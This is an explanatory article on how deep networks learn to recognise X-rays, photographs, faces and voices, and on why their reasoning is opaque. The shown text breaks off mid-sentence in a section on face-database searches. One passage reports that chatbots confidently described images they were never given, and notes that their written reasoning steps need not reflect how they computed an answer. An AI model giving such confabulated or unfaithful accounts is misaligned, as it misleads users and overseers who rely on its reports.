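# Why deep networks recognise images, faces and voices so well, and why people cannot easily follow how they do it

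## What a deep network computes and in what sense it is opaque

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, a photograph or a sound recording, and turns them into other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. An automatic procedure sets the constants, rather than a person, by adjusting them in many thousands of small steps until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Functions built this way now sort photographs, match faces, identify speakers and flag disease on medical scans, often about as accurately as skilled people and sometimes more so. Their builders can print out every constant and still be unable to explain why a particular input led to a particular output. This is usually called opacity, and a system that has it is called a black box.

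For example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays from a collection of 112,120 images from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each image has labels for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or fluid in the lungs (edema), which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. The network's input is an image shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, which gives 102,400 brightness values. Its output is 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one per finding. If a number passes a threshold the researchers had set beforehand, the program flags that finding.

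The researchers here are the trainers: they chose the images, the design of the network and the quantity that training should minimise. They can look up any constant and any intermediate number, and they know how often the outputs match the labels. A radiologist who used the finished network would be its operator, someone who acts on the outputs. The operator sees the X-ray, the word "cardiomegaly" and perhaps a probability. Neither of them sees a reason, in the sense of a statement like "the heart takes up more than half the width of the chest, so it is enlarged". (Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses a finer division, which separates the person who feeds in the data from the person who decides, and adds the examiner who audits the system and the person whom the decision affects. In a reading room the first two are usually the same radiologist.)

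### From brightness values to an output

The basic unit of the network is the neuron, which despite its name is a short piece of arithmetic. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define it in one line: multiply each input by a weight, add up the products, add one more constant (the bias), and put the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. Take a neuron with inputs 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.4, and a bias of −0.5. The total is

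(1.5 × 0.8) + (−2.0 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5

A common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's output, called its activation, is 0.5. If the second input rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the total drops to −0.3 and the activation is 0.

The flat stretch below zero puts a bend (a nonlinearity) in the function, and the benefit of having many layers depends on it. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without a bend somewhere, a network with a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

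A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and its activations serve as inputs to later layers. DenseNet-121 is named for its 121 layers. Nearly all of them use convolution, which means that each applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture. Near the end, the X-ray has become a grid of 10 by 10 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. The network averages these numbers over the grid to get a single list of 1,024 numbers, called the X-ray's embedding. Images that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings, which can be thought of as points that lie close together. The last layer has 14 neurons, one per finding, each with its own 1,024 weights. Their activation function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1.

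The network does only arithmetic, but it does a lot of it. The DenseNet-121 variants that *C²A* (2026) compares are small by current standards, yet they have between 8.5 and 12 million constants and need at least 5.8 billion arithmetic operations to label one X-ray. A person doing one operation per second, day and night, would need more than 180 years to do the same.

### How training sets the weights

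Training needs a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. Suppose the neuron above were the output neuron for cardiomegaly. The sigmoid turns its total of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62. Cross-entropy, a standard loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the label for this X-ray is "yes", the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47. It would be 0 for a perfect answer and very large for a confident wrong one.

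Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

For this neuron, the slope for each weight is (output − label) × input, so for the first weight it is (0.62 − 1) × 0.8, or about −0.30. With a learning rate of 0.5, that weight moves from 1.5 to 1.65. The other two weights move to −1.96 and 0.49, and the bias to −0.31. Nobody chose these new values or decided what they should stand for. The neuron now outputs 0.70 for the same X-ray instead of 0.62, and the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.35.

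Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate the slope for every weight in a deep network. Chapagai and colleagues started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further in two stages, using refined versions of gradient descent. They first trained only the last layer, for two passes through the training images, with a learning rate of 0.001. Then they trained the whole network on batches of 32 images, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0001. They saved copies during training and kept the one that did best on a separate set of validation images.

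A low loss on the training images proves little, since a function with millions of constants could simply store the answers. So trainers hold back a test set. Chapagai and colleagues kept 21,834 images out of training, and they split the collection by patient, so that no one's chest appeared on both sides. On the test set the network scored 0.847 on a measure called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding gets a higher output than a randomly chosen one without it, here averaged over the 14 findings; coin-flipping would score 0.5. The score is respectable, though it describes ranking only. Once the thresholds turned outputs into flags, about 64% of the flags on the test set disagreed with the labels. (Some of those flags were probably right, because the software that made the labels also makes mistakes.)

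A test set from the same hospital also cannot show how well a network will work elsewhere. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can have ordinary causes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, mentions a hospital that replaces its records software, a neighbourhood whose population changes, and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends more people to the doctor. When Chapagai and colleagues ran their network on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with the thresholds unchanged, the share of enlarged hearts that it flagged fell from 41% to 14%. For edema the share fell from 42% to under 1%. The network still ranked the images well, with an AUROC above 0.82 for both findings, but its outputs for sick patients had mostly fallen below the thresholds. An operator would have seen no sign of this on the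 screen.

Shift does not always reduce accuracy, and when it does, the errors can go in either direction. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, the same network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because panels of radiologists had labelled those images more carefully. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs on each of four public collections and tested each on the other three. One network's score fell from 0.848 on its own hospital's test set to 0.561, barely better than chance, on a collection from Boston. With thresholds carried over unchanged, most of their networks flagged problems too often at the new hospital, whereas the network in the Stanford test had flagged edema and enlarged hearts too rarely. An operator therefore cannot correct for a move with a simple rule such as trusting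 positive results a bit less.

### A rule whose author can give reasons

Radiologists could use the cardiothoracic ratio to detect an enlarged heart long before neural networks existed. The ratio is the widest diameter of the heart divided by the widest inner diameter of the chest, and a value of 0.5 or more suggests enlargement. According to *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio*, a physician named Danzer introduced it in 1919. A programmer could write the calculation in a few lines of code and justify each of them.

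*Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* checked the rule against magnetic resonance imaging and found no single cut-off with good accuracy. But people can explain the rule's mistakes. X-rays taken from front to back, or with the patient lying down, magnify the heart, which makes the ratio too high. A radiologist who knows this can discount the ratio on such images.

Among images with a recorded beam direction, 84% of the Stanford images were taken front-to-back, compared with 38% of the NIH test images. On front-to-back images, the 1919 rule would tend to find too many enlarged hearts, and the reason can be explained in one sentence. The network found too few. The beam direction, the scanner or the patients may have contributed to this, but we can't tell which from the network's weights.

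The last step of the network is easy to follow. The total for cardiomegaly is a sum of 1,024 products plus a bias, and anyone can sort the products by size. But if entry 417 of the embedding contributed the most, we still can't read off a reason, because no one assigned that entry a meaning. It is the average of 100 activations, each computed through a long series of earlier sums. In an ordinary statistical formula for heart disease, by contrast, a coefficient belongs to age or blood pressure. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes such networks as mathematically "fully transparent", since every weight is open to inspection, but also "largely semantically unintelligible".

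### Secrecy, training and scale

People who complain that an algorithm is a black box can mean different things. In a 2016 paper that much of the later literature builds on, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is that a company or state keeps the system secret. The second is that the people who encounter the system lack technical training. The third is a mismatch between optimisation over huge numbers of dimensions and the scale at which people reason.

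A system can be opaque in one of these senses but not the other. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It is opaque because its owner keeps it proprietary, though its documentation suggests that the calculation itself is simple enough to follow. By contrast, the chest X-ray network's images and design are public, and Chapagai and colleagues published their settings, including the learning rate. Still, nobody can say why the outputs for edema dropped at Stanford.

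Publishing every weight therefore removes the secrecy, or only part of it if the training data stay private. It does not help a reader who does not know what a weight is. Teaching can, and the material is not very hard. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often have to program backpropagation themselves. But a radiologist who took the course could check the worked example above and still be no closer to knowing why the network flagged a given patient. The people who trained the network are in the same position, despite having all the technical training available.

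A network's size accounts for only part of the remaining mismatch. Zednik observes that many networks represent abstract properties of their inputs in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual weights, so knowing each weight would not reveal those properties. A leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) call superposition a major obstacle to interpretation.

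A weight's training history doesn't explain its value either. Stein and Raidl distinguish not knowing why a finished network gives its outputs (prediction opacity) from not understanding how training produced that network (learning opacity). A trainer can record every update to a weight, but each update depends on the current values of all the other weights, and the course of training can depend on how the trainer drew the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, the same network learned its task from one kind of random start and failed to learn it at all from another. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. That seems right about training, but people might still come to understand the finished network, just as anatomists worked out what the heart does without knowing how it evolved.

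A recognition network reasons only in the sense that it carries out a chain of numerical transformations, turning 102,400 brightness values into successive layers of activations, then 1,024 numbers, and finally 14 outputs. This chain contains no premises that a person could dispute. A multimodal chatbot, which accepts images and replies in text, runs a similar chain but can also write out steps in ordinary language. Those steps are also output, and they need not describe the computation that produced the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading chatbots of late 2025 about images without supplying the images. On average, the chatbots confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

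It is not obvious why adjusting millions of weights to fit old examples should produce a function that works on new images, faces and voices, or whether that function depends on anything like what a person looks and listens for. A network can score well on a test by giving the right answers for the wrong reasons, so someone has to find out which cues it uses, either by analysing its activations or by generating a heatmap or a written explanation, if those can be trusted. Meanwhile, a radiologist with a flagged scan or a detective with a possible face match has to decide now. How do people in that position behave, can good test results make up for the missing reasons, and should the law let anyone use such a system on a patient or a suspect without knowing its reasons?

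## How training makes networks good at recognising images

The design of a convolutional network contains an assumption about pictures before any training starts: a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting everywhere. That is why it uses the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position, each time taking a weighted sum of the brightness values underneath. Here is a tiny piece of a photograph, dark on the left and bright on the right, with a 3 by 3 filter that detects vertical edges:

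```
Patch                       Filter
0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9       -1    0    1
0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9       -1    0    1
0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9       -1    0    1
0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9
```

In the top left position, the filter covers three rows that each read 0.1, 0.1, 0.9. Each row contributes (−1 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.9) = 0.8, so the total is 2.4. The total is also 2.4 in the three other positions where the filter fits into this patch. It would be 0 on an evenly grey patch, or on one that is dark at the top and bright at the bottom, because the negative weights cancel the positive ones. A patch that goes from bright to dark from left to right gives −2.4, which the usual activation function turns into 0. A high activation therefore marks a place where the picture gets brighter from left to right.

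Using the same weights at every position in the image (weight sharing) means a layer needs far fewer of them. If a layer had one neuron for each of the 102,400 pixels in the chest X-rays described earlier, and each neuron had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need more than 10 billion weights. The filter needs nine weights and a bias. Weight sharing also means that an edge detector learned from the left side of some pictures works on the right side of others.

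In many networks, a filter is followed by pooling, which keeps only one number from each small block of activations, often the largest. The four totals above form a 2 by 2 block, so pooling reduces them to a single 2.4. If the edge moves one pixel to the left or right, two of the totals drop to 0, but the largest is still 2.4. Pooling keeps the fact that there is an edge but discards its exact position, which helps the network recognise a dog that has shifted slightly in the frame.

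The next layer's filters take the activations of all the first layer's filters as their input. A second-layer filter could have positive weights for horizontal edges along its top row and for vertical edges down its left column, so its activation would be high at the top left corner of a window frame. With positive weights for diagonal edges in the right places as well, the filter would detect an arc. Each further layer also draws on a wider part of the picture. If layers of 3 by 3 filters alternate with 2 by 2 pooling, an activation depends on a square 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 8 in the second, 18 in the third and 38 in the fourth. As the square grows, it can contain a curve, then an eye or a wheel, and eventually a whole face or car. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked for the photographs that most strongly activated the neurons of a trained network, and found roughly this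 order from layer to layer.

### Why training has to find the filters

Engineers have written edge filters by hand since the 1960s, but this gets much harder a layer or two later. A middle layer with 256 3×3 filters, each of which takes in 256 sets of activations from the layer before, has 589,824 weights. People who can tell a husky from a wolf at a glance can't say which arrangements of edges distinguish them, let alone for every pose and every kind of light. The best weights for one layer also depend on the other layers, so nobody could set them one layer at a time.

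Gradient descent can turn random weights into an edge filter using only a slope for each weight, without a description of the husky. If a higher activation on the patch above would reduce the loss, the update raises each weight in proportion to the brightness of the pixel under it, so a weight over a bright pixel rises nine times as much as one over a dark pixel. If the same filter also has a high activation on plain grey walls, where that increases the loss, those updates lower all nine weights equally. After many updates of both kinds, the weights on the right are positive and the ones on the left are negative. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, each position in every training picture adds a term to the slope.

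In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto convinced most of the field with a convolutional network they entered in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images. A program got an image wrong if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, got 15.3% wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million weights. During training, many of the 96 filters in its first layer became detectors for edges at various angles, though nobody had designed them to do so. By 2015 the winning network's error was below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task.

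Banks were already using convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, was trained on far more labelled images and much faster processors, with a few improvements to the training method.

### Why depth helps

It is still surprising that the learned filters work on photographs outside the training set, because no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of possible images. A picture of only 16 pixels, with ten brightness levels each, can take 10<sup>16</sup> different forms. This rapid growth in the number of possible inputs as pixels are added is called the curse of dimensionality. Nothing about the networks themselves forces them to find general rules, either. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, although there was no general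 rule to learn. The same networks do well on new photographs when the labels are real, so part of the explanation must lie in the photographs.

One proposal is that images are compositional, which means that objects consist of parts, and the parts of smaller parts. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out what this would mean for the size of a network. Take a function of eight inputs that works like a knockout tournament. Four small functions each combine two inputs, two more combine those results, and a last one gives the answer. Let ε be the error one is willing to accept, n the number of inputs, and r a measure of how smooth the functions are. Leaving out constant factors, the number of neurons that guarantees this accuracy is

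one hidden layer: ε<sup>−n/r</sup>

a deep network with the same tree shape: (n − 1) × ε<sup>−2/r</sup>

With eight inputs, ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the shallow network needs 100 million neurons and the deep one needs 700. The number of inputs appears in the exponent of the first formula but only as a multiplier in the second. The deep network avoids the curse of dimensionality because each of its neurons handles a function of only two inputs.

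*Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) describes the condition for this result as locality, which means that every small function in the hierarchy must depend on only a few inputs. Convolutional networks are a special case, since each filter covers a small neighbourhood. Weight sharing further reduces the number of parameters, but Poggio and colleagues found that it is not the main source of the exponential advantage.

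The theorem proves that good weights exist if the function to be learned has this structure and the network's connections match it. It does not prove that gradient descent will find those weights, and it does not give the number of training examples needed. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a doctoral thesis, identifies this gap in the earlier theory and includes a model that addresses it.

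Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues set out that model, the random hierarchy model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). It produces artificial data as a grammar produces sentences. Each class label can turn into any of m different groups of s high-level features. Each feature in turn can become any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Groups that can stand for the same feature are synonyms. The model draws these rules at random once and keeps them fixed. The network receives only the bottom row of s<sup>L</sup> features and has to name the class.

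With 10 classes, 5 synonyms per feature (m), groups of two and four levels (L), each input has 16 elements, and there are about 305 billion possible inputs. A deep convolutional network needs roughly (number of classes) × m<sup>L</sup> training examples, which here is 10 × 5<sup>4</sup>, or 6,250. It needs so few because two groups that stand for the same feature occur equally often with each class, apart from chance variation, and about 6,250 examples are enough to distinguish this pattern from noise. The network can then treat the two groups alike, which makes the next level up a smaller problem of the same kind. For a network with a single hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the input.

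The formula rests on an argument about when the correlations become detectable and on experiments in which trained networks followed it closely, not on a proof. It also depends on the rules being random, because random rules make low-level features correlate with the class. When the task is to tell whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, no small group of pixels carries any information about the answer, so gradient descent has very little signal to learn from. The model also leaves out variations such as a dog half hidden behind a chair or photographed from above. It makes it plausible that ordinary training can exploit structure like that of real images, but nobody has shown that photographs follow such regular rules.

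### Patches and attention

In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network could recognise images almost entirely without convolution. Their vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches of 16 by 16. Learned weights turn each patch's 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours) into an embedding. The network adds numbers to the embedding that encode the patch's position, since it would otherwise have no information about which patches were next to each other.

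The network then combines information across patches through an operation called attention. From each patch's embedding, it computes three new lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, it multiplies that patch's query by every patch's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per patch. Suppose there are only three patches, and their scores (after a standard rescaling) are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patch's update is the average of the three patches' values, weighted by these shares. A typical vision transformer has a dozen or more layers, each of which runs a dozen such operations in parallel.

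A filter combines neighbouring pixels using the same weights for every picture. Attention can combine a paw in one corner with an ear in the opposite corner even in the first layer, and it recalculates how much each part contributes for each picture. But a transformer has to learn from data the preference for local patterns that is built into a convolutional network. When the Google team trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, their transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. They pulled ahead only after training on up to 300 million images.

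### Training without labels

Labelling 300 million photographs by hand is impractical, but the web is full of images that already have captions. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. It has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. A batch of four pairs (the real batches had 32,768) gives 16 ways to combine an image with a caption, four of them correct. CLIP computes the similarity of the two embeddings in each combination. For each image, a softmax turns the four similarities into probabilities, and the loss is again cross-entropy, with the true caption as the right answer. CLIP does the same for each caption across the images. Google's SigLIP (2023) treats each combination as a separate yes-or-no question with its own sigmoid, so it doesn't have to compare each image with the whole batch at once.

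A network trained in this way can sort pictures into categories that nobody set up beforehand. A user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the program picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP got 76% of ImageNet's test images right on the first guess without using any of the contest's labelled training images. A standard convolutional network trained on all of those images did about as well.

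But captions leave a lot out. People rarely write down which way a dog is facing or how many windows a house has, so the loss does little to make the network represent such details. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that, as a result, models built on CLIP wrongly answer basic questions about pairs of images that CLIP cannot tell apart but any person can.

Meta's DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) use no text during this stage. The program cuts two or more different views from one photograph, for example a large crop and a small one with altered colours. One network, the student, processes one view, and a second network, the teacher, processes another. Gradient descent changes the student to bring its output closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same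 output for every picture, so the method includes steps that keep the outputs spread out. The student also has to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. The outputs can match across crops only if the embedding depends on what the views have in common, which is often the object. DINOv2 trained on 142 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion. Trainers can then leave the network unchanged and fit one small layer on top with a modest number of labels.

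Multimodal chatbots contain vision networks of these general kinds. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, has a vision encoder of 401 million weights within a model of 2.8 trillion, according to its *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face. The encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and the language model processes them along with the words of the question. (Face-matching systems also work with embeddings, but compare them directly.)

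### How well networks recognise images in late 2026

Tests of sorting ordinary photographs no longer distinguish the best systems, so researchers have moved on to harder ones. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared six general-purpose models on 55 visual benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six in every row below. Scores are out of 100.

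| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with figures | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| Reading text in images | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Scientific and professional questions | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Counting objects | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 82.0 | 23.8 |

Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks that current models had not yet mastered, so the 77.0 for recognition does not mean that GPT-6 Astra misjudges a quarter of everyday photos. The order of the rows is more informative, because it shows that the model does best when it can combine the picture with knowledge and reasoning, and worse when the answer depends on looking closely.

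In medicine, too, a model can be good at answering questions about images but worse at locating or classifying what they show. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, against a reported human score of 45.5. On marking the location of findings on chest X-rays, it scored 61.5, while a specialised model called RadVLM scored 81.8. On pathology slides, it often outlined a cell nucleus correctly but got the cell type wrong. A specialised network scored 57.1 on that task, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score but well below the human score of 82.0. A hospital therefore can't assume that a chatbot that scores well on medical questions would also do well at a particular image-reading task.

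Scores on elementary visual tests have risen quickly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 puzzles of the kind found in books for young children, such as following a tangled line to its end or finding the odd one out. In January 2026, adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On puzzles about connecting lines, the model scored 13% and people scored about 90%. By July, the Hugging Face card listed scores close to the adult level, with 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These later models could write and run Python code, for example to enlarge part of an image, so better vision may not account for all of the gain.

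Newer tests have revealed new gaps. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 2,876 questions, each answered correctly by three people independently. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. It scored only 27.5% on counting. For a picture with 106 rings of a given colour, its three answers were 56, 78 and 121. In another picture, a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and all three times the model answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", the word one would expect there.

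These figures exaggerate the gap because Su and colleagues removed questions that the models already answered reliably. This probably explains much of the difference between 27.5% here and 82.7% for counting in the table. The test still shows that the best models get many pictures wrong that people find easy.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) selected the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* differently. Their reviewers rejected about 85% of the proposed tasks, mostly for being ambiguous or for testing only sharp eyesight. The remaining 522 are about things a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. Without the pictures, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so it was using them. The researchers then sorted 8,573 failures from the models they tested. They attributed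 53% to misreading what was visible (often by missing a decisive detail), 41% to wrong inferences about what was not shown, and only 5% to faulty logic.

Vendors' announcements are less useful for comparing networks with people. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, for example, reports a score of 73.5% on a test of reading dense professional charts, with no human score next to it.

The training objective helps explain this uneven profile. Cross-entropy compares an output with a label, CLIP's loss compares images with captions, and DINO's compares the outputs for two views of the same image. All three reward the right outputs without specifying how the network should arrive at them. Suppose that nearly all the dogs in a training set stand on grass. A network that detects snouts and a network that detects grass can then give the same outputs on those images. If they do, they have the same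 loss, and the objective does not favour the network that detects snouts.

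## How networks recognise faces and voices

A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has one output neuron for each category. That design would fail at a passport gate, because hardly anyone who uses the gate appeared in the training photographs. Adding an output for each new passport holder would require retraining the network each time, usually with a single photo of that person. Face recognition systems therefore use a network to turn each photo into an embedding, and a separate step measures the distance between two embeddings. If training has gone well, the embeddings of two photos of the same person are close together, even if that person never appeared in the training data.

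Training a network to produce useful distances is called metric learning. An early method, the triplet loss, used three photos at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and penalised the network unless the matching pair was closer than the mismatched pair by a set amount. Millions of photos give too many triplets to try them all, and the useful ones are hard to find. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) described an alternative that is now widely used for voices as well as faces.

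Their network starts out as an ordinary classifier. One of their training collections has 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people, and the last layer has a list of 512 weights for each of those people. A photo's embedding also has 512 numbers. The program rescales both lists to length 1, so that only their directions matter, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each person's weights come to act as a centre around which that person's photos gather. The loss for one photo is

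loss = −ln [ e<sup>s·cos(θ<sub>y</sub> + m)</sup> / ( e<sup>s·cos(θ<sub>y</sub> + m)</sup> + Σ<sub>j≠y</sub> e<sup>s·cos θ<sub>j</sub></sup> ) ]

- y is the person in the photo, and j runs over everyone else in the training set.
- θ<sub>y</sub> is the angle between the photo's embedding and the right person's centre, and θ<sub>j</sub> is the angle to person j's centre.
- s is a scaling factor, here 64. Cosines only range from −1 to 1, and without stretching them the softmax could never give a probability close to 1.
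- m is the margin, here 0.5 radians, or about 29°.

Suppose there are only two people, and a photo of Anna lies 40° from Anna's centre and 60° from Ben's. Without the margin, Anna's total would be 64 × cos 40° = 49 and Ben's would be 64 × cos 60° = 32. The softmax would give Anna a probability of more than 0.9999999, the loss would be almost zero, and gradient descent would leave the photo where it is. The margin adds 29° to the photo's angle from Anna's centre, making it 69°. Anna's total drops to about 23, below Ben's 32, and the loss is 8.7. The loss becomes small only when the photo is more than 29° closer to Anna's centre than to Ben's.

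An ordinary classifier only has to put each photo on the right side of a boundary, so two photos of Anna can both be classified correctly and still lie far apart. The distance between photos would then be no use for comparing strangers. The margin forces each person's photos into a tight cluster with a gap around it. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the angle between a photo and the centre for the person it shows fell from around 90° to around 30° during training.

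After training, the researchers removed the last layer, which had one output for each of the 85,000 people, and kept the part that produces embeddings. A smaller version, trained on half a million photos, correctly decided whether two photos showed the same person 99.5% of the time on a standard test. It was right about 95% of the time when one photo was a profile view or the two were taken many years apart. Like the losses used for photographs, this loss doesn't specify which cues the network should use. The information about identity is spread across all 512 numbers in the embedding.

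### From sound to a speaker or a sentence

A recording is stored as a waveform, a list of air pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. Waveforms are hard to compare directly because the same vowel gives quite different numbers if the recording starts a thousandth of a second later. Most systems therefore compute a spectrogram first. The program takes a 25-millisecond window, uses a Fourier transform to measure the energy at each frequency, then moves on by 10 milliseconds and repeats. It groups the frequencies into perhaps 80 bands, which are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Three seconds of speech become a grid of about 300 columns and 80 rows. A vowel appears as a stack of horizontal stripes and an "s" as a smudge near the top, so filters like those that detect edges in photographs can also work on sound.

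To recognise a speaker, a network processes the spectrogram and then averages its activations over time, so that two-second and twenty-second clips give embeddings of the same length. The remaining steps are the same as for faces. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) applies the ArcFace loss unchanged to speaker verification.

A transcript should be the same whoever is speaking, unlike a speaker embedding, which should stay the same for one speaker whatever the words are. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), a well-documented speech recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web with matching text. One transformer turns up to 30 seconds of spectrogram into embeddings. A second produces the transcript piece by piece. At each step, it uses the embeddings and the text produced so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece.

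The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript reads "the cat sat on a mat today", there are two errors in six words, a rate of 33%. A 2022 version of Whisper had a rate of 2.7% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties, where people talk over each other and over kitchen noise. By mid-2025, the best system on a public leaderboard of English tests, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, averaged 5.6%.

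Averages also hide differences between speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large American companies on interviews. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. They traced much of the gap to differences in pronunciation and rhythm.

Speech recognisers can also invent text. In a 2024 paper, Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder, and in recordings with long pauses. Whisper probably invents text because its second transformer assigns probabilities to possible next words even during silence, when the sound provides little information. Those probabilities then depend mostly on which words tend to follow in its training text. The invented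 sentence can be fluent, so a reader without the recording has no reason to doubt it.

### Match scores and thresholds

A program compares two faces or two voices by computing a match score, often based on the cosine between their embeddings. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

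The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measures both rates for face recognition programs from all over the world. Developers submit their programs in compiled form, and NIST runs them on photos that the developers have never had access to. It does not look at how the programs work. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on these tests, gives the scores of four programs for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart:

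| Program | Score | False match rate at that score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | below 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | below 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | no match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48 in 100 | no match |

Paravision's score of 0.41 is strong evidence that the two photos show the same man, but NEC's higher score of 0.56 is not, because each developer picks its own scale. The scale also often changes between versions of the same program. To interpret a score, an operator needs to know how often that version gives photos of two different people a score at least that high.

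Passport gates and phones make one-to-one checks, which compare a face with a single stored one. More than 350 programs have entered NIST's one-to-one test. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the program in 112th place on border photos missed 1.08% of true matches with the threshold set for one false match in a million. Voices are much harder to tell apart. In 2020, researchers at Ghent University published a speaker network and tested it on a standard test. At the threshold where both error rates were equal, it missed 0.87% of true matches, about the same share as the face program, but falsely matched about one pair of strangers in 115. Even if newer networks did ten times better, a voice match would be far weaker evidence than a face match.

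### One face against 12 million

In a one-to-many search, the program compares a photo with everyone in a database, called the gallery. If the photographed person is not in it, the expected number of false matches is the size of the gallery times the false match rate. For 12 million faces and a rate of one in a million, that is

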